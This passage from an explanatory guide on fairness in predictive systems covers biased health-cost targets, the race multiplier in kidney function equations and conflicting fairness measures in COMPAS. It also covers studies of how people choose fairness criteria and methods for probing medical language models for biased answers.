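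To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping white patients above the cut-off with black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, information no model has in advance, but Ragnedda and Ruiu present the rise as the result of replacing cost with a better target.

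In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the target. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and tested them on patients held out from training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
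|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but found almost as much of the avoidable cost, which is arguably closer to what such a programme is meant to prevent.

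Doctors had done little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, so the bias was probably not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same predictors and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

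Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so a specialist in health inequality could have foreseen that cost would understate black patients' needs. But other experts had accepted cost as the target. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. That test is sensible for an insurer setting a budget but poor for a hospital deciding whom to help. A team therefore needs experts in its intended use of the system, which may differ from the purpose for which the data was collected.

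### When the label misses some of the sick

A count of illnesses is a better target than cost, but it includes only conditions that somebody has recorded. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, black patients were sicker but averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients. Doctors therefore had fewer chances to notice new illnesses in black patients. If they missed more illness as a result, the real gap in health was larger than the study found.

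An invented example shows how missing diagnoses can hide a disparity. Two groups each contain 100 sick people. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in group A but only 70 in group B. The model finds 80% of the diagnosed cases in each group and none of the undiagnosed ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as sick | 100 | 70 |
| Found by the model | 80 | 56 |
| True positive rate according to the records | 80% | 80% |
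| True positive rate among all the sick | 80% | 56% |

The recorded true positive rates are equal, but the model misses 20 sick people in group A and 44 in group B. A better model that also flagged 15 of the 30 undiagnosed people in group B could look worse, because the records would count them as false positives. A developer who then adjusted the model to reduce group B's false positive rate would be training it to miss sick people.

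Clinicians can expose the problem through chart review. They read the full records of a sample of patients, including notes, letters and test results, and decide for themselves who was ill. They should agree on a written definition of the illness beforehand. Two clinicians should read each chart separately, without seeing the model's score or the recorded diagnosis and, as far as possible, without knowing the patient's group. Most of the charts should come from patients recorded as healthy, because the missing cases are among them.

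Which charts the reviewers read matters as much as how they read them. Suppose group B has 1,000 patients, of whom 70 have a recorded diagnosis and 930 don't, and 30 of the 930 are sick. A random sample of 100 charts from the 930 will contain about three sick patients. The team could infer that doctors had missed about 28 cases, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 79. Reviewers will learn more if they add charts where a missed case is likely, such as those of undiagnosed patients with an abnormal test result or repeated visits for the same symptom. If 150 patients fit these criteria and the clinicians find that 25 of them are sick, group B has at least 95 sick patients, including the 70 already diagnosed. The model found 56 of those 95, or 59%. The reviewers must search group A's charts in the same way, or they may find more missed cases in group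 B only because they looked harder there.

Chart review has limits because the charts come from the same health system as the labels. If no doctor ordered a test, the notes may show nothing, and a doctor who thought a patient was exaggerating will have written notes that make the patient seem well. The team may then need to offer a sample of patients a new examination. Other fields have their own versions of chart review. An experienced caseworker, for example, can reread closed benefit files and judge which "fraud" cases were mistakes on a form. Experienced readers like this can also check synthetic data for records of people who could not exist.

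### Reviewing the input variables

Experts should also review the variables the model uses to make predictions. They need to ask what each variable measures, why it should help predict the target, and whether it means the same thing in every group. For example, a count of missed appointments might reflect a lack of interest among patients who live near a clinic, but an unreliable bus among those who live farther away. Reviewers should also check that staff would know each variable's value at the time of prediction. Lenders' red, yellow and green lists are one way to record the result of such a review.

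Data alone often can't show why a variable predicts an outcome. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, use the example of visa decisions. An applicant's country of origin may affect both their religion and their chance of a visa. Religion may or may not also affect the decision directly, and without further assumptions the same dataset could fit either account. Kusner and Loftus recommend experiments where possible, such as sending out two profiles that differ only in the name. They also recommend using expert knowledge, especially from the social sciences, to identify which variables influence which and what important factors are missing from the data. An immigration lawyer, for instance, might know that officials ask applicants of one religion for extra documents.

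Experts' explanations can also be wrong, and a whole profession may accept one for years.

### The race multiplier in kidney medicine

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly is slow, costly and invasive, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. From 1999 until 2021, the leading US equations multiplied the estimate for black patients by a fixed number, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

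Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace the multiplier to a study of 1,628 patients with kidney disease, about 12% of them black. Study staff assigned each patient's ethnicity, probably by looking at their skin. The researchers found that black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so they added a multiplier, which was 1.21 in a later standard version. Because muscle produces creatinine, they supported the multiplier by writing that black people had greater muscle mass on average. But the studies they cited had poorly chosen samples and no validated way to measure muscle. A 2009 equation based on a much larger set of patients reduced the multiplier to 1.159.

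Specialists had reason to see the 1999 equation as progress. An earlier equation was based on data from 249 Canadian men whose race was not reported, while the data for the new one included women and black patients. The new equation was also more accurate than the earlier one in a test on a group of black patients with high blood pressure.

The multiplier could delay a transplant. According to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, patients who are not yet on dialysis need an estimated GFR below 20 to receive priority points on the waiting list. If the 2009 equation gives a black patient 18 before the multiplier, multiplying by 1.159 raises the estimate to 20.9. The patient then doesn't qualify, although a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test does. The black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted figure fell below about 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159). Mohottige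 and colleagues describe a study of 1,658 black patients which found that without the multiplier they would have reached the threshold 1.9 years sooner.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the equations. It included kidney specialists, pharmacists, medical geneticists, biostatisticians and laboratory specialists, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. Patients also took part. Over ten months the task force identified 26 approaches and narrowed them to five (American Society of Nephrology, 2021). It compared their accuracy against measured GFR and considered whether laboratories could run the tests, the diversity of the patients whose data were used to develop each equation, and the effects on patients' care. In 2021 it recommended a new equation that researchers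 had fitted without race, together with wider use of cystatin C, a blood marker that diet affects less than creatinine.

Some people had argued for keeping the multiplier because they feared that lower estimates would lead doctors to give black patients too little chemotherapy, refuse them the diabetes drug metformin or exclude them from clinical trials. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for black and other patients with the same measured GFR. He also cites a projection that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not black.

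Williams has a point about accuracy. If average creatinine levels differ between two groups with equally healthy kidneys, an equation that ignores race will tend to err in opposite directions for the two groups. But an average from a few US studies may not hold elsewhere. The equations with the multiplier performed poorly in African populations and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe. The task force also had to judge which errors did more harm, and this was partly a moral question.

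Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time patients had already lost. The US transplant network (OPTN) banned race-based estimates from July 2022 and now lets black candidates who meet its criteria recover that time. By June 2025, hospitals had obtained corrections for 21,119 candidates, HealthDay reports. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, puts the average gain at 1.7 years and links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates. But fewer than one in three black candidates received a correction, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

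Old medical records used to train a model may contain GFR estimates that include the multiplier. The dataset might have no column for race, and the team couldn't tell from the estimates alone that a formula had raised some of them. Combining records from before and after a hospital changed its equation would also mix two scales. A kidney specialist or laboratory manager could tell the team when the change happened, and the team could then recalculate every estimate from the original creatinine results.

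But if a team had asked a kidney specialist in 2010 whether the multiplier was sound, the specialist would probably have said it was standard practice. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they all learned the same rule from the same studies. Reviewers should therefore ask for the evidence behind a rule: who took part in the original study, how the researchers decided which group each person belonged to, and whether anyone has directly measured the supposed cause. They should also ask who in the field disagrees and talk to at least one of them.

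### Mapping the process behind the data

In many organisations, a label results from a long series of decisions. In recruitment data, for instance, "hired" depends on who heard about the job, who wrote the description, who read the CVs and who spoke up in the final meeting. An expert who sees only the finished dataset may not think of all these steps. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to go through them in order, adapted from safety engineering, where analysts look for conditions that could cause an accident before one happens.

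Fairness Hazard Analysis begins with a diagram of the process, showing each activity, decision and person involved. Analysts and people who know the organisation then examine every step and list its hazards, the ways it could treat someone unfairly. They rate each hazard by its impact, from none to critical, and its likelihood, from rare to systemic. For example, a hazard with moderate impact that is likely to occur counts as a medium-high risk. They also identify the first later decision that each hazard would affect, because that is the last chance to catch the problem before it spreads. They then propose a change to the process for each hazard. If they consider a difference in treatment justified, they record it with the reason, so that others can challenge it.

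Broccia and colleagues tried the method on recruitment at two organisations, a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a school with about 150 staff within a Swiss university. Two researchers interviewed the human resources staff, mapped the recruitment process and asked the staff to correct the map. The researchers then looked for hazards separately and compared their lists. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in its process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. Their lists shared only seven of the manufacturer's hazards and six of the school's, so either researcher working alone would have missed several.

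Many of the hazards would distort a dataset of past hires. The manufacturer looked for a suitable internal candidate before advertising a job, so outsiders who might have been better would never appear in the records. At both organisations, tired reviewers might judge later candidates differently from earlier ones. The school used a language model to write interview questions, which could favour applicants who had practised with the same model.

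The school's human resources staff rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, because one of them had to approve each stage of a professorial appointment. They also pointed out that the researchers had missed the hazard of informal and exceptional personnel decisions, which took place outside the official process and so didn't appear in the diagram. The manufacturer's human resources director accepted most of the hazards but said extroversion could be a genuine requirement for some jobs. She agreed that the layout of a CV might sway reviewers but refused to impose a standard application form because it would make the company seem impersonal.

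Her refusal may have been reasonable, but it shows a weakness in relying on the people who run a process to judge its faults. They know which safeguards exist and have an interest in believing they work. No job applicants took part in either case, and they might have viewed a standard form differently.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Only three practitioners took part, the manufacturer's feedback session lasted 30 minutes, and one of the two analysts had led the method's development. Broccia and colleagues did not test whether their risk ratings were reliable or whether the proposed changes made hiring fairer. But the practitioners said the exercise had made them think about risks they had overlooked, particularly in their use of generative AI. That makes it a reasonable way to prepare for a review of hiring data, though the hazards it lists are unconfirmed until someone checks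 them against actual cases.

### Questions to ask experts about a dataset

Wherever possible, experts should answer these questions with an example or a source that the team can check:

- Who creates each record, and what do they use it for?
- Who never enters the data, or disappears from it before the outcome is known?
- Whose problems do staff tend to miss, and whose do they look for most closely?
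- What do people enter when they don't know the answer?
- Which values come from a formula or another model, and has that formula changed?
- Which variables mean different things for different groups?
- When did the rules, forms or software change?
- Which accepted practices behind these data do critics in the field dispute, and on what evidence?
- What other source could show that the label is wrong?

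## Choosing fairness measures

Even with a sound target and reliable labels, a team still has to decide which differences between groups to treat as a problem. It can't demand equality on every measure, because the measures conflict when a condition is more common in one group than in another. Any expert can follow the arithmetic behind this conflict.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a share *p* of a group's *N* members have the condition that a system should detect, such as a disease. Three steps give the group's false positive rate (FPR):

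1. The group has *pN* members with the condition. The system correctly flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR), which makes TPR × *pN* true positives.
2. If precision is 70%, every 70 true positives come with 30 false ones. In general, there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives for each true positive.
3. Multiplying these two figures gives the number of false positives, and dividing the result by the (1 − *p*)*N* members without the condition gives the FPR.

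*N* cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

In an example with two groups of 1,000 people, the condition affects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The system's precision and TPR are both 70% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Don't have the condition | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
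| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system finds the same share of people with the condition in each. But a person without the condition is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more true positives, and therefore more false positives, because the ratio between them is the same in both groups. It also has fewer people without the condition, so each of them is more likely to be flagged.

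Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to describe three choices open to a developer. In each, two of the measures are equal and the third has to differ. Applied to the example, they look like this:

| Equal in both groups | Different | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (70%) and TPR (70%) | FPR | 30% | 7.5% |
| Precision (70%) and FPR (7.5%) | TPR | 17.5% | 70% |
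| TPR (70%) and FPR (30%) | Precision | 70% | 37% |

A developer could get the results in the middle row by discarding three-quarters of group A's flags at random, but the system would then miss more than 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the condition. The bottom row requires 180 more false positives in group B. Both changes achieve equality by making the system worse for one group. A better model would reduce the harm, but the conflict would remain unless precision reached 100%, which would make the FPR zero in both groups. Chouldechova thought that letting precision differ between groups might be the best choice in some cases. A developer can do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, though that could count as disparate treatment where discrimination law applies.

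*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the many systems that produce a probability instead of a flag. It considers three requirements. Scores should match actual rates within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30%, for example, have the condition. People who have the condition should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of the condition. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so a panel of experts who replaced the model would face the same conflict.

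### The dispute over COMPAS

This arithmetic lay behind a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica. The analysis compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' arrests over the following two years, and counted medium and high scores as "higher risk".

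| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share rearrested (*p*) | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both races, which the precision figures support. ProPublica answered that the tool looked very different from a defendant's point of view, because black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which figure mattered.

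Chouldechova showed that with these rearrest rates and equal precision, the error rates had to differ. To lower black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%.

The arithmetic doesn't show that a gap of this size was acceptable. Chouldechova found considerable gaps even among defendants with few earlier offences and among those facing only minor charges. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

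The rearrest rates are also open to question. US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as "not rearrested" may have committed another offence. If police catch offenders from one group more often, *p* is wrong. ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting it lowers the overall share of people rearrested within two years from 45.1% to 36.2%. Precision changes too, because it depends on the mix of people who are and aren't rearrested. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because each is calculated from only one of those sets of people. A team that chooses precision therefore needs to be especially sure that its data contain the right proportion of positive cases.

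### What experts know about the choice

A fairness measure matters because of what happens to people after the system flags them. If a flag brings a penalty, the false positive rate shows how often people in each group who should not have been flagged receive it. Chouldechova showed that, under a simple sentencing rule, the difference in average penalty between people in two groups who do not reoffend equals the extra penalty for a higher-risk rating multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With the Broward County figures, if a higher-risk rating added ten months in custody, black defendants who were not rearrested would serve about 2.1 months more on average than their white counterparts.

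If a flag brings help, the true positive rate is usually more informative. US federal courts, for example, have a risk score intended to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. But a flag may be less helpful than its designer says. A probation officer might know that the "support" consists of weekly appointments and that missing one can send a person back to jail. The team would then have to compare both error rates.

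Precision matters most to the people who act on a flag. If precision differs between groups, a flag is weaker evidence about members of one group than of the other. Staff who notice this difference have a reason to start treating the groups differently, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out for scores.

Experts can also estimate how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a missed case does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct decisions do none. If a person has the condition with probability *q*, the expected harm is 1 − *q* from flagging them and *cq* from not flagging them, so flagging is better when *q* is above 1/(1 + *c*). Chouldechova cites estimates of *c* for reoffending from 2.6 to more than 15. A value of 2.6 would put the threshold at 28%, and a value of 15 would put it at about 6%.

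When estimates differ that much, the team can ask who made them and what those people see. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but seldom learns that a detained one would have committed none. A defence lawyer sees clients lose jobs and homes after a few weeks in jail. If the team asks only judges, its value for *c* may be too high.

### Asking people what they consider fair

Researchers have tried to find out which fairness measure people prefer by inferring it from their choice between two models, or by asking them about individual decisions. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked 58 lay people, and later another 66, to judge a model's decisions on loan applications. In the first study, participants could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model gave to each fact about the applicant. The researchers then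 retrained the model on the answers.

Participants don't need to learn technical definitions for these tasks, but the researcher has to guess the principle behind their answers. Using the answers directly also has risks. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a loan model, in which participants' changes to the weights made the model fairer overall by one measure, but some people's changes made it less fair.

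The alternative is to explain the measures and ask people about them. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. The interviews were about a tool like the one that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In 90-minute video calls, participants compared pairs of invented cases, looked for similar cases that the algorithm had treated differently, and examined its results for whole groups. The researchers also asked whether a fair algorithm should meet each of three criteria for five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race.

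Participants supported equalized odds in 66.7% of the answers, demographic parity in 43.3%, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 41.7%. They liked equalized odds because they wanted the tool to be accurate for everyone, but they generally opposed lowering its accuracy for one group to match another's. Several rejected demographic parity because they expected real differences in risk between groups. One participant pointed out that children under five aren't at school, so fewer adults see them. Abuse of older children might therefore be reported more often even if it isn't more common. A data scientist who used reports to measure abuse would misestimate the share of children at risk in both age groups.

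Participants disagreed about how the algorithm should treat race. One parent wanted it to ignore race for fear of systemic racism, while a student wanted families of colour to have priority because they were more likely to need help. But a high-risk rating in child welfare can lead to support or to the removal of a child, so giving a group priority for help would also expose it to more investigations.

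The yes-or-no answers were hard to interpret because participants understood the questions differently. When asked whether a fair algorithm should give groups equal rates of high-risk ratings, some considered whether equal rates would be enough to make it fair, while others considered whether fairness required them. A few objected only to forcing the rates to match and might have accepted equal rates that arose on their own. Interviewers should therefore ask separately whether equal rates are sufficient for fairness, whether they are necessary, and whether an algorithm should be forced to produce them.

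Participants also disagreed when judging individual cases. All 12 gave the same answer for only one of 14 pairs of cases, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated the cases equally. Cheng and colleagues saw no difference between the parents' and social workers' patterns of answers, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. For ethical reasons, they did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study lacks the views of the people with most to lose from a false positive.

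### When people write their own criteria

A list of ready-made measures limits what participants can ask for. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training devise their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. Twelve had been approved for a loan before. The model used 20 facts about each applicant to predict good or bad credit and was right 76% of the time.

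Each participant first explained in ordinary language what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing measures as examples and helped them turn their ideas into something a computer could check, using a prototype with menus for groups, measures and thresholds. When a participant couldn't express an idea with the prototype, they described or sketched it, a researcher wrote the code, and the participant confirmed that the result was what they meant. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

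Only 15 of the participants' 47 criteria used an existing measure unchanged. Another eight combined several measures and required the model to pass all of them. Six were new measures of outcomes, and 18 concerned how the model used information, regardless of the results. For example, one participant wanted the model to give credit history the most weight and ignore gender and age.

They also chose groups that engineers don't usually compare. Thirteen of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure applied it to attributes that the law does not protect. One required that unskilled workers with good credit have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else with good credit. Another participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset typically protect only the young. Most participants would tolerate a deviation of no more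 than 20% from their ideal, and two rejected a fixed limit because they thought it should depend on circumstances.

Some of these criteria wouldn't achieve what the participants who wrote them wanted. Ten of the 18 criteria on the use of information required the developer to leave certain facts out of the training data, often gender or whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Other variables can act as proxies for the omitted facts, so the disparity may remain. If the lender also stops recording gender, nobody can measure the disparity. One participant saw this problem and suggested that a lender might still collect such data for statistics. An analyst who hears "leave gender out" should ask whether the person wants the model not to use gender or wants women and men to have equal chances, because a model that doesn't use gender can still give them unequal chances.

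The participants were people whom credit models might affect, not loan officers, and the researchers recruited them through one university's networks. Seeing eight measures beforehand may also have shaped what they wrote. The study can't show which criteria the public prefers, but it shows that many people's ideas of fairness don't fit the standard list. Professionals' views may differ from those of the participants. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) cites research on lending in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while people who worked in lending cared mainly about whether similar individuals received similar treatment.

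### Whether people understand what they choose

A person's preference for a fairness measure means little if they have misunderstood it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding in two online surveys. In the first, 147 people read an explanation of demographic parity as a rule for a decision such as hiring, then answered nine questions about it and got 6.2 right on average. Those who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, while those who had relied on their own idea of fairness averaged 4.9.

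In the second survey, each of 349 people saw one of four rules. The hardest to understand required equal false negative rates, meaning that the employer must turn down the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. More educated people understood the rules better. People who understood a rule poorly tended to criticise it less, so a lack of objections at a meeting may only mean that nobody followed the explanation.

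Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, worked with human resources (HR) specialists to build FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. They then tested 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, all recruited online. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, with built-in biases by age, gender and language fluency that HR employees had said were common.

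The dashboard showed four measures for each group:

- how far the group's rate of vacancy suggestions was from the average
- the impact ratio
- how often similar candidates received the same result
- how often a candidate's result would change if a sensitive attribute, such as gender, were different

The tool also combined the fairness measures into an overall score, and users could change the weight of each measure. After a tutorial and a first test of understanding, participants spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. They picked an attribute and named the group that faced the most bias, adjusted the weights to match their own view of fairness, and looked for a cause of the bias they had found. Then they took the same test again.

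Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute, such as "gender", instead of the group, and 14 were wrong. The median score for understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. Neither this score nor participants' own opinion of their understanding predicted who would find the right group, but time spent on the task did. Successful participants were also younger.

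People could succeed without understanding because they could read the worst-scoring groups off the dashboard. Their confidence in their understanding correlated strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) but only weakly with their test scores (0.26). Verheyden and colleagues concluded that such a tool can help people spot bias but is unsafe for bigger decisions unless someone checks what its users have understood.

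HR employees and job seekers did not differ significantly in understanding, confidence, mental effort or success at finding the group. Among the HR employees, years of experience made no difference to success either. The study can't show that professional knowledge is useless in judging fairness.

The study had only 35 people in each group, and their scores varied widely, so the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15 percentage points or more. They could easily have missed a real advantage of ten points. The job seekers were also seven years younger on average than the HR employees, and younger people did better at finding the disadvantaged group, which may have hidden an advantage for the HR employees.

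HR knowledge was also of little use in the tasks. The candidates were invented, with no real employers, forms or managers behind them, so nobody could recognise a career gap as parental leave or recall that a local firm had closed. Synthetic data let the researchers know which answers were right, which is rarely possible with real records. But it is better suited to testing whether people can read a dashboard than whether they can explain a disparity.

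The 43.2% also needs careful interpretation. Most of the marks depended on understanding the overall score, which is particular to this dashboard, and only 16% were for questions directly about the definitions of measures. The researchers deliberately made some questions hard. The small improvement may partly reflect taking the same test twice. The participants' answers also had no consequences. Staff who used such a tool every month might learn much more. The study does show that a job in HR and less than half an hour with a well-designed tool don't guarantee understanding, and that people's confidence doesn't reveal when they have misunderstood.

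### A procedure for choosing

The choice of measure should begin with counts of people, because a percentage alone does not show which group it is a share of. ProPublica misdescribed its own figures in its reply to Northpointe, giving 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk black and white defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. They were the shares of black and white defendants not rearrested who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the mistake reversed which group had the higher error rate.

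In the city's project to predict serious debt, the team might give its two debt counsellors and two people who have been in debt a sheet with these invented figures:

| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heading for serious debt | 200 | 100 |
| Found by the model | 120 | 80 |
| Missed by the model | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged by mistake | 40 | 45 |

Which group the model favours, if either, depends on the measure. The false positive rate is 5% for both groups. Precision is higher for the self-employed, at 75% compared with 64% for employees. But the model finds only 60% of the self-employed households that need help, compared with 80% of the employees' households that do.

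Before asking for opinions, the team should check that everyone can use the sheet. Three questions would do:

- The model has flagged a self-employed household. How likely is it to be a mistake? (40 out of 160, or 25%.)
- A self-employed household is heading for serious debt. How likely is the model to miss it? (80 out of 200, or 40%.)
- If the city lowers the score that triggers a visit, what will happen to missed households and unwelcome visits? (The city will usually miss fewer households and make more unwelcome visits.)

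Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the views of people who pass such a check. This would stop those who confidently misread the measures from steering the group, but it would also reduce the influence of people with less education, whom the system may affect most. It is better to treat a wrong answer as a fault in the explanation and explain again. Someone who still finds the measures confusing can say whether a missed household or an unwelcome visit is worse, and an analyst can translate that into a measure and confirm it with them.

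The team should then interview each person alone, so that nobody defers to the most senior expert. The interviewer can use the questions in Luo and colleagues' EARN procedure, in which each participant ranks their three preferred measures, sets the largest gap they would accept and gives their reasons. The interviewer should also ask whether the person sees equality as a requirement or a goal, and whether they would accept worse results for one group to achieve it.

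The participants should meet only after that. In the EARN procedure, they review the definitions together before they negotiate. The city can ask families it has already visited if participants disagree about whether visits frighten families, but they need to bargain or vote if they disagree about how much distress is worth causing to reach one more household. The reasons behind a vote are lost unless somebody writes them down.

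The city might record that the true positive rates of the two groups may differ by no more than ten percentage points, because a household that the model misses gets no offer of help. The present model has a gap of 20 points, so it fails. The city would also record that the participants rejected equal precision because it would have allowed the model to keep missing self-employed households. One woman who had been in debt objected, and the city would include her objection. She wanted a limit of 30 unwelcome visits per 1,000 households, because a visit from an official had once made her stop answering the door. The head of the debt service would sign a statement of the reasons for overruling the objection and set a date to review it, once the city had asked the first 100 households how they felt about the visit.

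## Searching for failures that standard tests miss

All the measures in the previous section depend on groups that someone has chosen in advance and an outcome that a computer can count. The city, for example, could compare self-employed households with employees only because someone had thought to separate them. Both requirements are hard to meet with language models, which answer in prose. Users can ask anything, often without saying who they are, and the harm may lie in a passing remark, an omission or a false assumption that the answer doesn't correct.

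*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2024. One question asked whether doctors should refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to palliative care specialists, considering that pain is a natural part of ageing. The model recommended the referral, so it would have passed a test that counted recommendations. But it also agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing, which is untrue and could lead a doctor who believes it to leave other old patients in pain. In the second example, the model recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic dying patient, but mentioned cultural factors and fears of addiction only for the Hispanic patient. Three palliative care physicians read both examples, and all of them found bias in each.

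### The steps of a search

A team can look for such failures systematically:

1. People who know the field write scenarios from practice, especially ones in which they have seen someone treated badly.
2. An analyst changes one detail of a scenario, such as the patient's age, and compares the answers.
3. Raters judge the answers against a rubric, a written guide to the kinds of bias they should look for.
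4. The team compares raters from different backgrounds before it combines their ratings.
5. The team saves each failure as a test that it can rerun whenever the model changes.

### Seven sets of medical questions

The fullest published example comes from Google. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model that others have long since overtaken. Its scores are now history, but researchers still use the method. The team assembled 4,619 examples, which it called EquityMedQA, in seven datasets:

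| Dataset | Size | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 questions | People wrote openly biased or hostile questions, with typing errors and unfinished sentences |
| EHAI | 300 questions | People wrote well-meant questions about US health care that might draw a harmful answer |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 questions | Researchers studied the model's past failures and wrote questions to provoke similar ones |
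| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 questions | Med-PaLM 2 rewrote the questions behind the same failures |
| TRINDS | 106 questions | Researchers invented patients with tropical diseases, each in a suitable place |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Researchers changed one detail, such as race or location |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Med-PaLM 2 did the same for a wider mix of identities |

Working from past failures is probably the easiest part for others to copy. The researchers began with 121 answers that at least one of three physicians had called biased. In these answers, the model repeatedly accepted a prejudiced premise, overlooked social causes of illness, or brought in a patient's group when it was irrelevant. Over three rounds, the researchers wrote questions to target these faults, read the model's answers, and used what they learned to write the next batch. Letting the model write the questions was much faster,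 but raters generally found less bias in the resulting answers than when people wrote the questions.

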